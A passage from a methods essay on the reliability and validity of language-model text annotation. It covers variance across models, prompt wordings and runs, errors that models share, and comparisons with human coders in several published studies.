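| Six models, one wording | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.75 |
| Two models, three wordings | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.75 |
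| Three models, two wordings | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.77 |
| Six models, each with its own wording | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.86 |

Running one prompt six times on one model raises reliability from 0.50 to only 0.60, while spreading the six calls over two models and three wordings raises it to 0.75. The table overstates the benefit of repetition, because it treats all the leftover variance as noise between runs. If half of that variance were specific to particular combinations of item, model and wording, six runs of one prompt would reach only 0.55, while two models and three wordings would still reach 0.75.

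The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.86 for six calls because it assumes that each added call helps average out all the error. That holds only in the last row, where each call uses a new model and a new wording. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) shows how wrong the prediction can be with a California science test in which raters scored students' written answers to five practical tasks. With one rater per answer, reliability was 0.70. Spearman–Brown predicts 0.82 for two raters, but the actual estimate was 0.72, because most of the error came from students doing well on some tasks and badly on others, and little came from the raters. Doubling the tasks to ten, with one rater, gave 0.82.

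With a single model, the item-by-model error stays at 0.20 regardless of the number of wordings and runs, so reliability in the example can't exceed 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks on which a model judges chatbots. Those benchmarks are meant to tell chatbots apart, and adding test questions can't average out one judge's bias toward a particular chatbot. On MT-Bench, two judges reached a reliability of 0.75 with 30 questions, while one judge needed 77. One judge could not have reached 0.80 with any number of questions.

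### Messing's safety labels

Messing measured these components for safety labelling. Four chatbots responded to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Three models then judged whether each of 141 responses was safe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight runs. About 94% of the labels were "safe".

The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences between responses within a hazard category for 20.8%, and the interaction between item and judge for 16.7%. Wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Compared with one judge and one wording, three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many calls. Using all five wordings with eight runs of each cut it by only 5% more and required 120 times as many calls as the one-judge, one-wording design.

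The percentages describe the error in the *average* safety rate, and most sources of error shrink when a researcher averages over 141 responses. Messing's formula divides the variance in the judges' general strictness by 3, the number of judges, and the item-by-judge variance by 3 × 141. It divides the noise between runs by 141 × 3 × 5 × 8, or 16,920, and by more if the temperature also varies. The noise therefore contributes less than 0.5% of the error, even though Messing describes it as large for individual responses.

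A question-answer feature needs reliable differences between items, so the division by 141 doesn't apply. Without that division, the published shares imply that the item-by-judge variance for a single response is about 54 times the variance in the judges' general strictness and about 2.4 times the variance between responses. One judge's labels would therefore have a reliability of at most 1 / (1 + 2.4) = 0.29, and the average of three judges at most 0.55. Leftover noise and item-by-wording effects would lower both figures. Reliability is low partly because only about 6% of labels are "unsafe" and the judges disagree mainly about those cases.

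The 0.5% also understates how much wording matters, because it covers only the effect a wording has on all three judges alike. The wording-by-judge term accounted for another 12.4%, after averaging over five wordings. For one judge with one wording, this term would be about 1.4 times as large as the variance between judges. Different wordings made different judges stricter, and these effects largely cancelled out across the panel, which can't happen with a single judge.

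Messing also measured the effect of averaging on individual items. In 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better, averaging ratings over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the judges compared the two answers directly, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

### One pair of business plans

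Camuffo and colleagues give a much more alarming account, in which choices such as which model to use and how to word the prompt shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Their main experiments all used the same pair of business descriptions. They repeatedly asked a model which business was better and recorded how strongly it favored business A.

The largest shift, 85 points, came from telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the startup's founder. Messing's rule that all the wordings must measure the same thing would exclude this change of role. Rewordings meant to preserve the question's meaning moved the result by at most 28 points. Asking which description was better written, instead of which business was more likely to succeed, moved it by about 13. An endorsement from Elon Musk, compared with one from an unknown person, had a similar effect.

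Answers also varied widely between models. Six models each answered the original question 20 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose business A every time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time, and the other four chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

With only one pair of descriptions, we can't tell whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose B in general or only in this pair, so $\nu_m$ and $\nu_{im}$ can't be separated. If the model favors B in this pair and A in the next, its preferences cancel in an average over many pairs. The choice of model then has little effect on the average, but still has a large effect on individual pairs. So Camuffo and colleagues' large shifts are compatible with small shares in a study like Messing's.

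The tasks also differ. Most of Messing's responses were clearly safe, whereas reasonable investors could disagree about which startup will succeed, and close judgments are easier to change. Finally, Camuffo and colleagues measured shifts in percentage points, which are not shares of variance. To calculate a share, they would have needed many pairs, so that they could compare the shifts with the real differences between pairs.

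Because there are no differences between items, the paper's average kappa of 0.026 between models is also uninformative. The paper acknowledges that the order of the repeated answers has no meaning, so even two models with identical preferences should get a kappa of about 0.

The measured effect of wording depends heavily on which wordings a researcher includes. Messing also tested models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, with four versions of the prompt. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the terms involving wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in average accuracy. Messing had dropped a fifth version, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including that version and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the 2.7% to 70%.

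Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, estimated differences between individual texts, which is closer to what a feature requires. Seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded 120 essays by students of Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. The reliability of one model's grade was 0.54 for stories and 0.65 for replies to emails. Based on the published variance components, averaging the grades of four models would raise the reliability for stories to about 0.82. These models are old, and grading an essay takes more judgment than spotting a place name. Each model also graded each essay only once, so we can't tell from the data how much averaging repeated grades from the same model would reduce the error.

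### Spending a budget of calls

A researcher needs a pilot to find out which kind of repetition is worth adding. The most informative design tests every wording with every model on the same sample of items, with at least two runs of each combination. Software for mixed-effects models can then estimate the variance components. The pilot can be fairly small. In one of Messing's demonstrations, a pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a full study eight times its size. But one model with one wording is not enough, because no formula can recover a separate variance for the rater from such data, as Zhu explains.

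The model must also generate its response anew in each repeated run. Anand sent requests through a service that saved earlier responses, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies. A researcher who missed this would conclude that the models had almost no noise. Anand noticed the copies because the service returned an identifier with each response.

Once the components are known, the formula gives the gain in reliability from each extra call. For yes/no labels, Camuffo and colleagues recommend at least three wordings with ten runs each from one model, and preferably three to five wordings with 20 runs each from two models. With the shares in the example, the minimum takes 30 calls per item and gives a reliability of 0.68, while two models and three wordings with one run each give 0.75 with six calls. The smallest version of the preferred design takes 120 calls and gives 0.79,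 while three models and three wordings with one run each give 0.80 with nine calls. Many runs are useful for measuring the noise in a pilot, but repeating them on every item makes sense only if noise is most of the error.

An even cheaper plan, based on the last row of the earlier table, is to pair a new model with a new wording in each call. This plan suits the pilot poorly because it mixes the effects of models and wordings. It works well for the full collection if every item gets the same six pairings.

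Some designs deliberately break that condition. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates judges through a benchmark so that each one scores an equal share of the responses. This estimates a chatbot's average score efficiently because the strict and lenient judges cancel out. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, the top-ranked chatbot differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of trials with rotation, compared with 51% with a single judge.

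Rotating models from text to text would add error to a feature. If a strict model rates one text and a lenient model rates the next, the difference in strictness looks like a difference between the texts. In Zhu and colleagues' figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses, the variance between questions was 0.393, the variance between judges was 0.427 and the remaining variance was 0.830. If the same judge scored every response, the reliability of one score would be 0.393 / (0.393 + 0.830) = 0.32. With a different judge for each response, it would be about 0.24, because the variance between judges is added to the denominator.

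Adding raters doesn't always improve reliability. For the email replies in Song and colleagues' study, one human and one model together were more reliable than one human and two models. The models were less reliable than the human, and adding the second model raised their combined weight in a simple average from a half to two thirds. A researcher who finds that one model is much noisier than the others can give it less weight or leave it out.

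Improving the prompt may cost less than any of this. Anand compared a generic scoring guide for MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instructions, which include a wider scale and reference answers. Using the benchmark's instructions reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 from 18 to 3. Those figures are for telling chatbots apart, so they don't apply directly to concept questions. But a definition that states whether an unnamed hospital counts as a place could remove item-by-model error that would otherwise take several models to average out.

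### Are models a sample or a choice?

The calculations so far treat the models as a random sample from a larger population of models the researcher might have used, as Song and colleagues do. Messing treats the models as fixed, arguing that people choose them deliberately and usually don't want to generalize to others.

Treating the model as fixed can raise the coefficient a great deal. The model's tendencies will then recur whenever someone repeats the study, so the item-by-model variance moves from the error to the stable part. In the example with six runs of one prompt, reliability rises from 0.60 to (0.50 + 0.20) / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.033) = 0.84. With two models and three wordings, it rises from 0.75 to 0.90. In each case, both coefficients are calculated from the same answers. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module first published in 1992, includes an example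 in which fixing the essay topics on a writing test raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, but the higher figure supports no conclusions about how students would do on other topics.

Treating the model as fixed is reasonable if the feature only has to predict something and the same model will always supply the answers. It is harder to defend for an interpretive claim. Someone who says that a brain area responds to places means places, not whatever LLaMA-3 labels as places. If another competent model would mark different texts, the disagreement is error for that claim. The same applies to wordings, unless the researcher cares about one exact phrasing.

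Models are hard to treat as a random sample because there is no agreed population to sample from. Anand estimated the single-judge ceiling for MT-Bench at 0.60 with nine judges and at 0.80 with only the six current models. The nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge from a different provider. A coefficient that generalizes over models therefore means little unless the researcher says which models were eligible. With two or three models, the estimate of the item-by-model variance will also be very rough.

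Models are not independent draws either. After adjusting for differences in how judges used the scale, Anand found that disagreement between model families was 2.17 times as large as disagreement within them. Using two models from one company may therefore overstate how well the answers would hold up with other models. It seems best to choose competent models from different families and report the coefficient both with the model fixed and with the model as a source of error. A large gap between the two figures means that the feature depends on which model's answers are used.

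Even models from different families can share mistakes. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons under several kinds of prompt, and compared the ratings with how much the students learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variation in the error, and the models shared much of the rest. A mistake that every model makes about the same item raises the coefficient, as does a mistake that one model makes under every wording.

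## Answers that are consistent and wrong

Models can agree perfectly across runs and wordings and still all mistake homesickness for grief. Reliability is therefore necessary for trusting the answers, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right. Hayes and Krippendorff write that researchers can trust conclusions from coded data only after demonstrating the data's reliability.

### How reliability limits validity

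The argument has four steps:

1. Answers are evidence about a concept only if they vary with it from item to item.
2. Noise that changes from run to run doesn't vary with the concept.
3. So the noisier the answers, the less closely they can follow the concept.
4. Reliability counts everything that recurs as stable, including mistakes, so even perfectly reliable answers may follow something else.

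If $C$ is the concept, $X$ the answers and $T$ their stable part, as before, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(X, C) = \sqrt{\text{reliability}} \times \operatorname{corr}(T, C).$$

Answers can't correlate with the concept at more than the square root of their reliability, so a reliability of 0.67 limits the correlation to 0.82. How close the correlation comes to that limit depends on $\operatorname{corr}(T, C)$, which no reliability coefficient measures.

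*Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* objects to an assumption behind this argument, that every text has one right answer. Some texts are ambiguous, and disagreement about them can reflect a real property of the text. This is a good reason not to treat all disagreement as error. However, $C$ in the formula could be the share of careful readers who would say yes, rather than a single yes or no, and answers could still be perfectly consistent without tracking that share.

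### A rule that searches for "grief"

Suppose a rule answers "Is the text about grief?" with yes whenever the text contains the word "grief". Of 100 texts, 20 are about grief, and the word appears in 8 of them. It also appears in 4 other texts, in phrases such as "good grief" and "the printer gave us grief". The rule gives the same answers every time, so its test-retest reliability is 1. But it is right about only 84 texts, four more than a rule that always answered no, and its answers correlate with the truth at 0.43.

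The rule's answers aren't valid, though, because they miss most of the texts about grief and include texts about printers. *Reliability vs. Validity* (2025) points out that valid answers represent only the intended concept.

Rewording the question may not expose the problem. "Is the text about grief?" and "Does the text deal with grief?" contain the same noun, so a rule that searches for the noun gives the same answers to both, and split-prompt reliability is 1. Asking about "mourning" would change the search. A set of wordings that don't all share the key word is a stronger test, although synonyms are more likely to differ in meaning.

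Although language models don't search for a single word, they can consistently label a neighboring concept instead of the intended one. For example, Benara and colleagues' models counted other quantitative fields as math research.

### Why repetition can't reveal the mistake

Each answer can be written as the truth, plus an error $B_i$ that recurs, plus noise:

$$X_{ir} = C_i + B_i + E_{ir}.$$

Subtracting one run from another leaves $E_{i1} - E_{i2}$. The true value and the recurring error both cancel, so comparing runs cannot reveal the recurring error, no matter how many runs there are. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls this systematic error and gives examples, such as a model that consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on some styles of language.

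Comparing two models reveals recurring errors that only one of them makes, but not those they share. Models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text or because their developers trained them in similar ways.

Suppose that 30 of 100 texts are about grief, and that two models both label the same ten texts about other kinds of sadness as grief. Each model also makes four mistakes that the other doesn't.

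| Texts | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About grief | 26 | yes | yes |
| About grief | 2 | no | yes |
| About grief | 2 | yes | no |
| About other sadness | 10 | yes | yes |
| About something else | 2 | yes | no |
| About something else | 2 | no | yes |
| About something else | 56 | no | no |

The models give different answers for 8 texts, and each answers yes for 40. Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so the kappa between them is (0.92 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.83. Each model mislabels 14 texts. Chance agreement with the truth is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, so each model's kappa with the truth is (0.86 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.70.

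If the models made just as many mistakes but independently, the kappa between them would be about 0.51. Making the same mistakes raises it to 0.83 without making either model more accurate.

When errors are independent, the correlation between two raters equals the product of their correlations with the truth. Here each model correlates with the truth at 0.71, so the correlation between them is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.51. A researcher who saw a correlation of 0.83 and assumed independent errors would estimate each model's correlation with the truth at √0.83 = 0.91, which is far too high.

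Discarding the texts on which the models disagree removes every mistake that only one model makes, but leaves the mistakes they share. Of the 36 texts that both models label as grief, 10 are about something else.

### Consensus among models without agreement with people

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the correlation between each model's average scores and the average of nine human raters was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen, but its scores were further from the human scores and were 23 points too high on average.

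The two judges correlated with the human scores at 0.275 and 0.340, and with each other at 0.53. If they had nothing in common except what the human scores measure, their correlation with each other would be about 0.275 × 0.340 = 0.09 by the product rule. Most of their agreement must therefore come from something else.

These models are old, and they judged answers written by GPT-2, which is much older and weaker. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, which is very high for separate ratings of open-ended answers. If the raters influenced one another, their average is a weaker standard than it appears.

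*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test. Five models rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three people rated each answer. Two of the three criteria, linguistic acceptability and the presence of hallucinations (made-up content), required subjective judgment. The third, task quality, concerned requirements that a rater could check. The table gives the average correlation between two models, between two people, and between a model and a person.

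| Criterion | Two models | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the subjective criteria, models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but much less with people. Noise can't explain the difference. If models and people were measuring the same thing with independent errors, the correlation between a model and a person would be about the geometric mean of the model-model and person-person correlations, which is 0.36 for linguistic acceptability. The actual correlation is 58% of the predicted value for linguistic acceptability, 67% for hallucinations and 83% for task quality. Judging whether a text mentions a place is probably more like judging task quality, while judging whether a sentence expresses skepticism is probably more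 like judging the subjective criteria.

Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the models' scores. For linguistic acceptability, one model's scores correlated with the average of two people's scores at about 0.25, and the average of all five models' scores correlated at 0.38. They project that averaging an unlimited number of such models would reach about 0.40, still below the 0.43 that a third person reached. For hallucinations, the projected limit is 0.43 and the human figure is 0.44, a difference that may not mean much. Even so, that comparison favors the models, because averaging removes nearly all the noise from their scores, while the person's scores are not averaged.

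In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities evaluated 199 AI-generated stories about living with diabetes. They marked phrases that seemed culturally connected to their community and labelled each with a category, such as food or forms of address. A model judge did the same. The researchers measured agreement with F1, which is calculated the same way as positive agreement. For marked phrases, F1 was 0.78 between the judge's own runs and 0.42 between two people. Between the judge and the people, F1 was 0.09 when both the phrase and the category had to match exactly.

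The score of 0.09 exaggerates the disagreement, because the judge tended to mark whole clauses where people marked a few words. The score rises to 0.22 if the categories must match but the phrases need only share more than half the words of the shorter one, and to 0.46 if only the categories must match. The closest comparisons for categories are 0.88 between the judge's runs and 0.67 between people, so the judge still agreed with itself much more than with the human labels.

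Five models also scored how well each whole story fitted its community. For the Luo stories, their scores correlated with people's at 0.82 to 0.89, so models can agree closely with people on such a task. For the AmaXhosa stories, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.40. All five models rated the Xichangana stories 36 to 45 points higher than the community's representatives did, who gave them an average of 24.5. The representatives complained, among other things, that the stories' Portuguese sounded Brazilian.

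In the published figures, every model's average for every community fell between about 58 and 78, while people's averages ranged from 24.5 to 76.2. The models' agreement alone would have suggested that the communities' stories were similar in quality. Different people rated each community's stories, so differences in strictness may explain some of the range in people's averages. The four Xichangana raters also agreed poorly with one another about individual stories.

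### Measuring shared errors directly

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. However, 33% is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people answering independently might also choose the same one.

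This measure doesn't work for yes/no questions because they have only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. Researchers instead measure whether the models tend to be wrong about the same texts. They code each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate the two models' codes across the texts. In the grief example, each model is wrong about 14 texts and both are wrong about 10, which gives an error correlation of 0.67.

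If $n$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, averaging their errors reduces the variance only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. The two models in the grief example are worth 2 / 1.67 = 1.2 independent ones. However many models a researcher adds, the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$.

Two recent studies calculated this number for panels of judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, mostly had models choose the better of two responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

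| Panel | Raters | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli: nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

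In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature hardly affected the error correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 people, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent models was only 2.7.

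Wrong labels in a benchmark can also make models' errors look correlated, especially when the models are accurate. Suppose three models each appear to be wrong on 8% of items, but half of those are mislabeled items that all three answered correctly. Even if their real errors are independent, their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for the small models. That is weak evidence about the leading models, because they make far fewer real errors. Wrong labels could therefore account for part of the 0.56 correlation between GPT, Claude and Grok.

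The problem is more extreme in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between the predictions of three models. But even two ideal forecasters who gave every event its true probability would have identical errors, because they couldn't know how uncertain events would turn out.

Voting helps less when models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When Hardy and Kim had models rate mathematics lessons, keeping only the unanimous ratings worsened the match with students' learning.

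### What agreement between unlike models is worth

Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's main test, the majority answer was correct for 90.9% of items when all nine models agreed and for 63.1% when they didn't. But unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent, because nine independent models would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

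Researchers can also use disagreement between models to find doubtful texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models with human coders on yes/no tasks from 14 political science studies. Models disagreed more about the texts that people disagreed about, which suggests that the text or the coding rule was ambiguous. A researcher can send those texts to a person or clarify the question. Comparing models won't catch a text that every model gets wrong in the same way.

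Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make different mistakes. Models from different companies can still make the same ones. Anand found more disagreement between model families than within them, but the three highest error correlations in Kohli's panel were between models from different families. Adding weak models for their independence can also make the combined answers worse. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading and small models, but their mixed panel was slightly less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%) because the small models made many more mistakes.

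### Known-answer items

To find an error that all the models share, a researcher needs some answers that don't come from those models. *Known-answer items* are texts whose right answer is known in advance, either because people labelled them carefully or because someone wrote them to have or lack the concept. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. They used about 100 in some of their tests.

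A random sample shows how common the mistakes are in the collection. If a shared mistake affects 10% of texts, 30 random texts have a 96% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 2%, the chance is 45%, and reaching 95% takes about 150 texts. For a rare concept, checking texts that the models marked yes is more efficient. In the grief example, a quarter of each model's yeses come from the shared mistake, so checking ten yeses would probably reveal it. The researcher should also check some noes, since missed cases appear only among the noes.

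Random texts may include few difficult cases, so it also helps to add near misses, such as texts that discuss homesickness or use the phrase "good grief". Accuracy on these shouldn't count toward the estimate for the whole collection, because the researcher picked them for their difficulty.

The labels used to check a model's answers must not come from similar models, because a mistake the models share would count as a correct answer. Kohli therefore avoided a newer version of one benchmark, in which language models had supplied some of the labels.

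### Edited pairs

In ordinary texts, grief tends to come with funerals, tears and sad words, so a model can score well by responding to any of these. An *edited pair* separates them by changing the concept and keeping as much of the text as possible. Here are three invented sentences, with the answers of the keyword rule and of a model that counts all sadness as grief:

| Text | Right answer | Keyword rule | Sadness model |
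|---|---|---|---|
| She cried all night after her husband's funeral. | yes | no | yes |
| She cried all night after her team's defeat. | no | no | yes |
| Good grief, she cried all night after her team's defeat. | no | yes | yes |

The correct answer changes between the first two sentences, but neither rater's answer does. The correct answer is the same for the last two, but the keyword rule's answer changes. Both kinds of edit are necessary, because a model that changed its answer after every edit would pass the first kind, and a model that always said no would pass the second.

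Running a model twice on the same text doesn't reveal an error it makes both times, because subtracting one answer from the other cancels both the error and the correct value. Subtracting the model's answers to the original text and an edited version also cancels the effect of whatever the two versions share, but it leaves the effect of the edit.

Edits are rarely perfect, though. The first pair also swaps "funeral" for "defeat", so a model that searched for "funeral" would pass. Such shortcuts are less likely to work across many pairs that express grief in different ways. A person should check that each edit changes the right answer only when it is supposed to, especially if a language model wrote the edits. Pairs also test only the confusions their writer thought of, while a random sample of known-answer texts can reveal mistakes nobody expected.

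## Model raters compared with human annotators

People usually supply the answers for known-answer texts, and they make mistakes, change their minds and disagree with one another. If a model's answers correlate with one person's at 0.6, the model may be doing badly, or it may be doing as well as a second person would.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison compares one run of a model with one person. Suppose that every rater, human or model, independently gets 90% of yes/no answers right. Two people then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of texts. A majority vote of three people is right 97.2% of the time, so the model agrees with the vote on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 88% of texts. A paper that reported 88% for the model and 82% for people would make the model look better than a person, although both are 90% accurate. Averaging several runs of the model before comparing it with individual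 people has a similar effect.

The model and the people also need the same instructions, the same information and the same texts, since reliability depends on the collection. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, had GPT models read about 10,000 baseball fans' comments on a game and guess the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the experience. The best combination of prompt and model came within one point 69% of the time. The capable models did so for 83% to 86% of clearly positive comments, but only 42% to 44% of comments about problems such as long lines. Hong and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a bias in how the models read complaints and part to information that isn't in the text, since a fan can complain about parking and still have loved the game. Another person reading the comment would lack that information too, so it is fairer to compare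 the models with other readers' guesses than with the fans' own ratings.

Finally, a fair comparison takes account of how consistent people are with themselves. If two raters' random errors are unrelated, the correlation between their answers is

$$\operatorname{corr}(A, B) = \sqrt{r_A\, r_B} \times \operatorname{corr}(T_A, T_B),$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the raters' test-retest reliabilities and $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the stable parts of their answers. Suppose that each person has a reliability of 0.70 and the model has 0.95, and that the stable parts correlate at 0.9 for every pair of raters. Two people then correlate at 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, while the model and a person correlate at √(0.70 × 0.95) × 0.9 = 0.73. The model agrees with people better than they agree with one another, but only because it is less noisy. It doesn't understand the concept any better.

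### How consistent people are with themselves

People can repeat their own answers almost perfectly when the rules are strict. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one specialist annotated the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The documents are formulaic, so the same word sequences recurred weeks or months later, when the specialist had no record of the earlier decisions. The part-of-speech labels matched 99.3% of the time, and the decisions about which word depends on which matched every time. But the specialist was correcting a parser's output, so some of the consistency may come from the parser producing the same output each time.

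Sorting news articles by topic leaves more room for judgment. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person relabelled a set of articles without seeing the earlier labels, and Krippendorff's alpha between the two passes was about 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the same test.

Ratings of how subjective a text is were even less stable. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rated 250 texts a second time. Each person's new ratings correlated only moderately with their old ones, and less than the two people's new ratings correlated with each other (0.678). The choice of texts probably contributed to this, because the sample included texts on which the two people had originally differed by more than 50 points. When two ratings differ that much, at least one is often unusual, and an unusual rating tends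 to be less extreme the second time. People would probably look more consistent on ordinary texts.

A person's changes of mind can also follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared an expert reader with three families of language models. The expert and the models divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's causal function with one of seven states. When the expert repeated the task months later, the boundaries fell in much the same places, but the labels differed in all three myths. The expert's two sequences of labels were much the same but started one step apart. The models' boundaries were not consistently more or less stable than their labels. Shvets suggests using this difference to detect supposedly human annotations that came from a model, but one reader and three myths are weak evidence for such a test.

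Each of these studies tested only one or two people, so they don't give a reliable estimate of how consistently people repeat their own labels. They do show that labels from one person's single pass are a noisy standard for any question that requires interpretation.

### Fourteen tasks from political science

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, by Nakamura, Tan and Yean, reports a much larger comparison. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning or gun control, from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026 labelled every text yes or no, following the same written instructions, known as a codebook. The students did not train together or discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information that the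 models lacked.

The students' agreement with one another varied enormously, as these six tasks show:

| Concept | Alpha between students | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 98.7% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88.0% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87.3% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90.0% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53.3% |

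Alpha is low for climate security and commercial issues partly because those concepts are rare. Rarity can't explain the result for emotive rhetoric, where the students agreed on barely more than half of the texts.

On the seven tasks with the highest alphas, the students' agreement with one another averaged 0.61. All the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' average fell to 0.28, and the same 12 models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with the students.

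Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. This fairly describes the better models, but 0.47 is well short of 0.61, so the choice of model still matters. On the less reliable tasks, all 12 models agreed with the students at least as well as the students agreed among themselves. This could be because the models' answers contain less random error, as in the example with 0.63 and 0.73. Having the students label the same texts twice would help test that explanation. But matching people whose alpha is 0.28 means little, because labels that unreliable are of little use as a feature, whether they come from people or models.

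The codebooks might also have favored the models, since GPT-5.5 helped to draft them from the published articles. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison on three more studies that had their own detailed codebooks. For nostalgia in party politics, the original coders agreed with one another at 0.56, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them at 0.54. For types of political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 agreed with the original labels at 0.64, compared with 0.46 for the students.

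### Experts, crowd workers and difficult texts

The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker did one task, labelling the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The workers agreed with the students much less than the models did. For climate security and fiscal policy, five political scientists who specialize in those subjects labelled the same texts. The table shows how often pairs of raters gave the same answer on those two tasks.

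| Pair of raters | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two students | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| Expert and model | 90% | 56% |
| Student and model | 96% | 58% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The researchers chose the texts in the right-hand column because models disagreed about them, so two models are bound to disagree often there. The experts' agreement did not have to fall as well, but it dropped to 60%, compared with the 50% expected from two people answering by coin toss. Expertise evidently did not settle the difficult cases. The crowd workers disagreed about easy and difficult texts alike, which suggests that many of their disagreements came from inattention or misunderstanding.

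A second test used all 14 tasks. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on its label and ambiguous if they didn't. They then compared each model's labels with those of the student they had set aside. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched that student on 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

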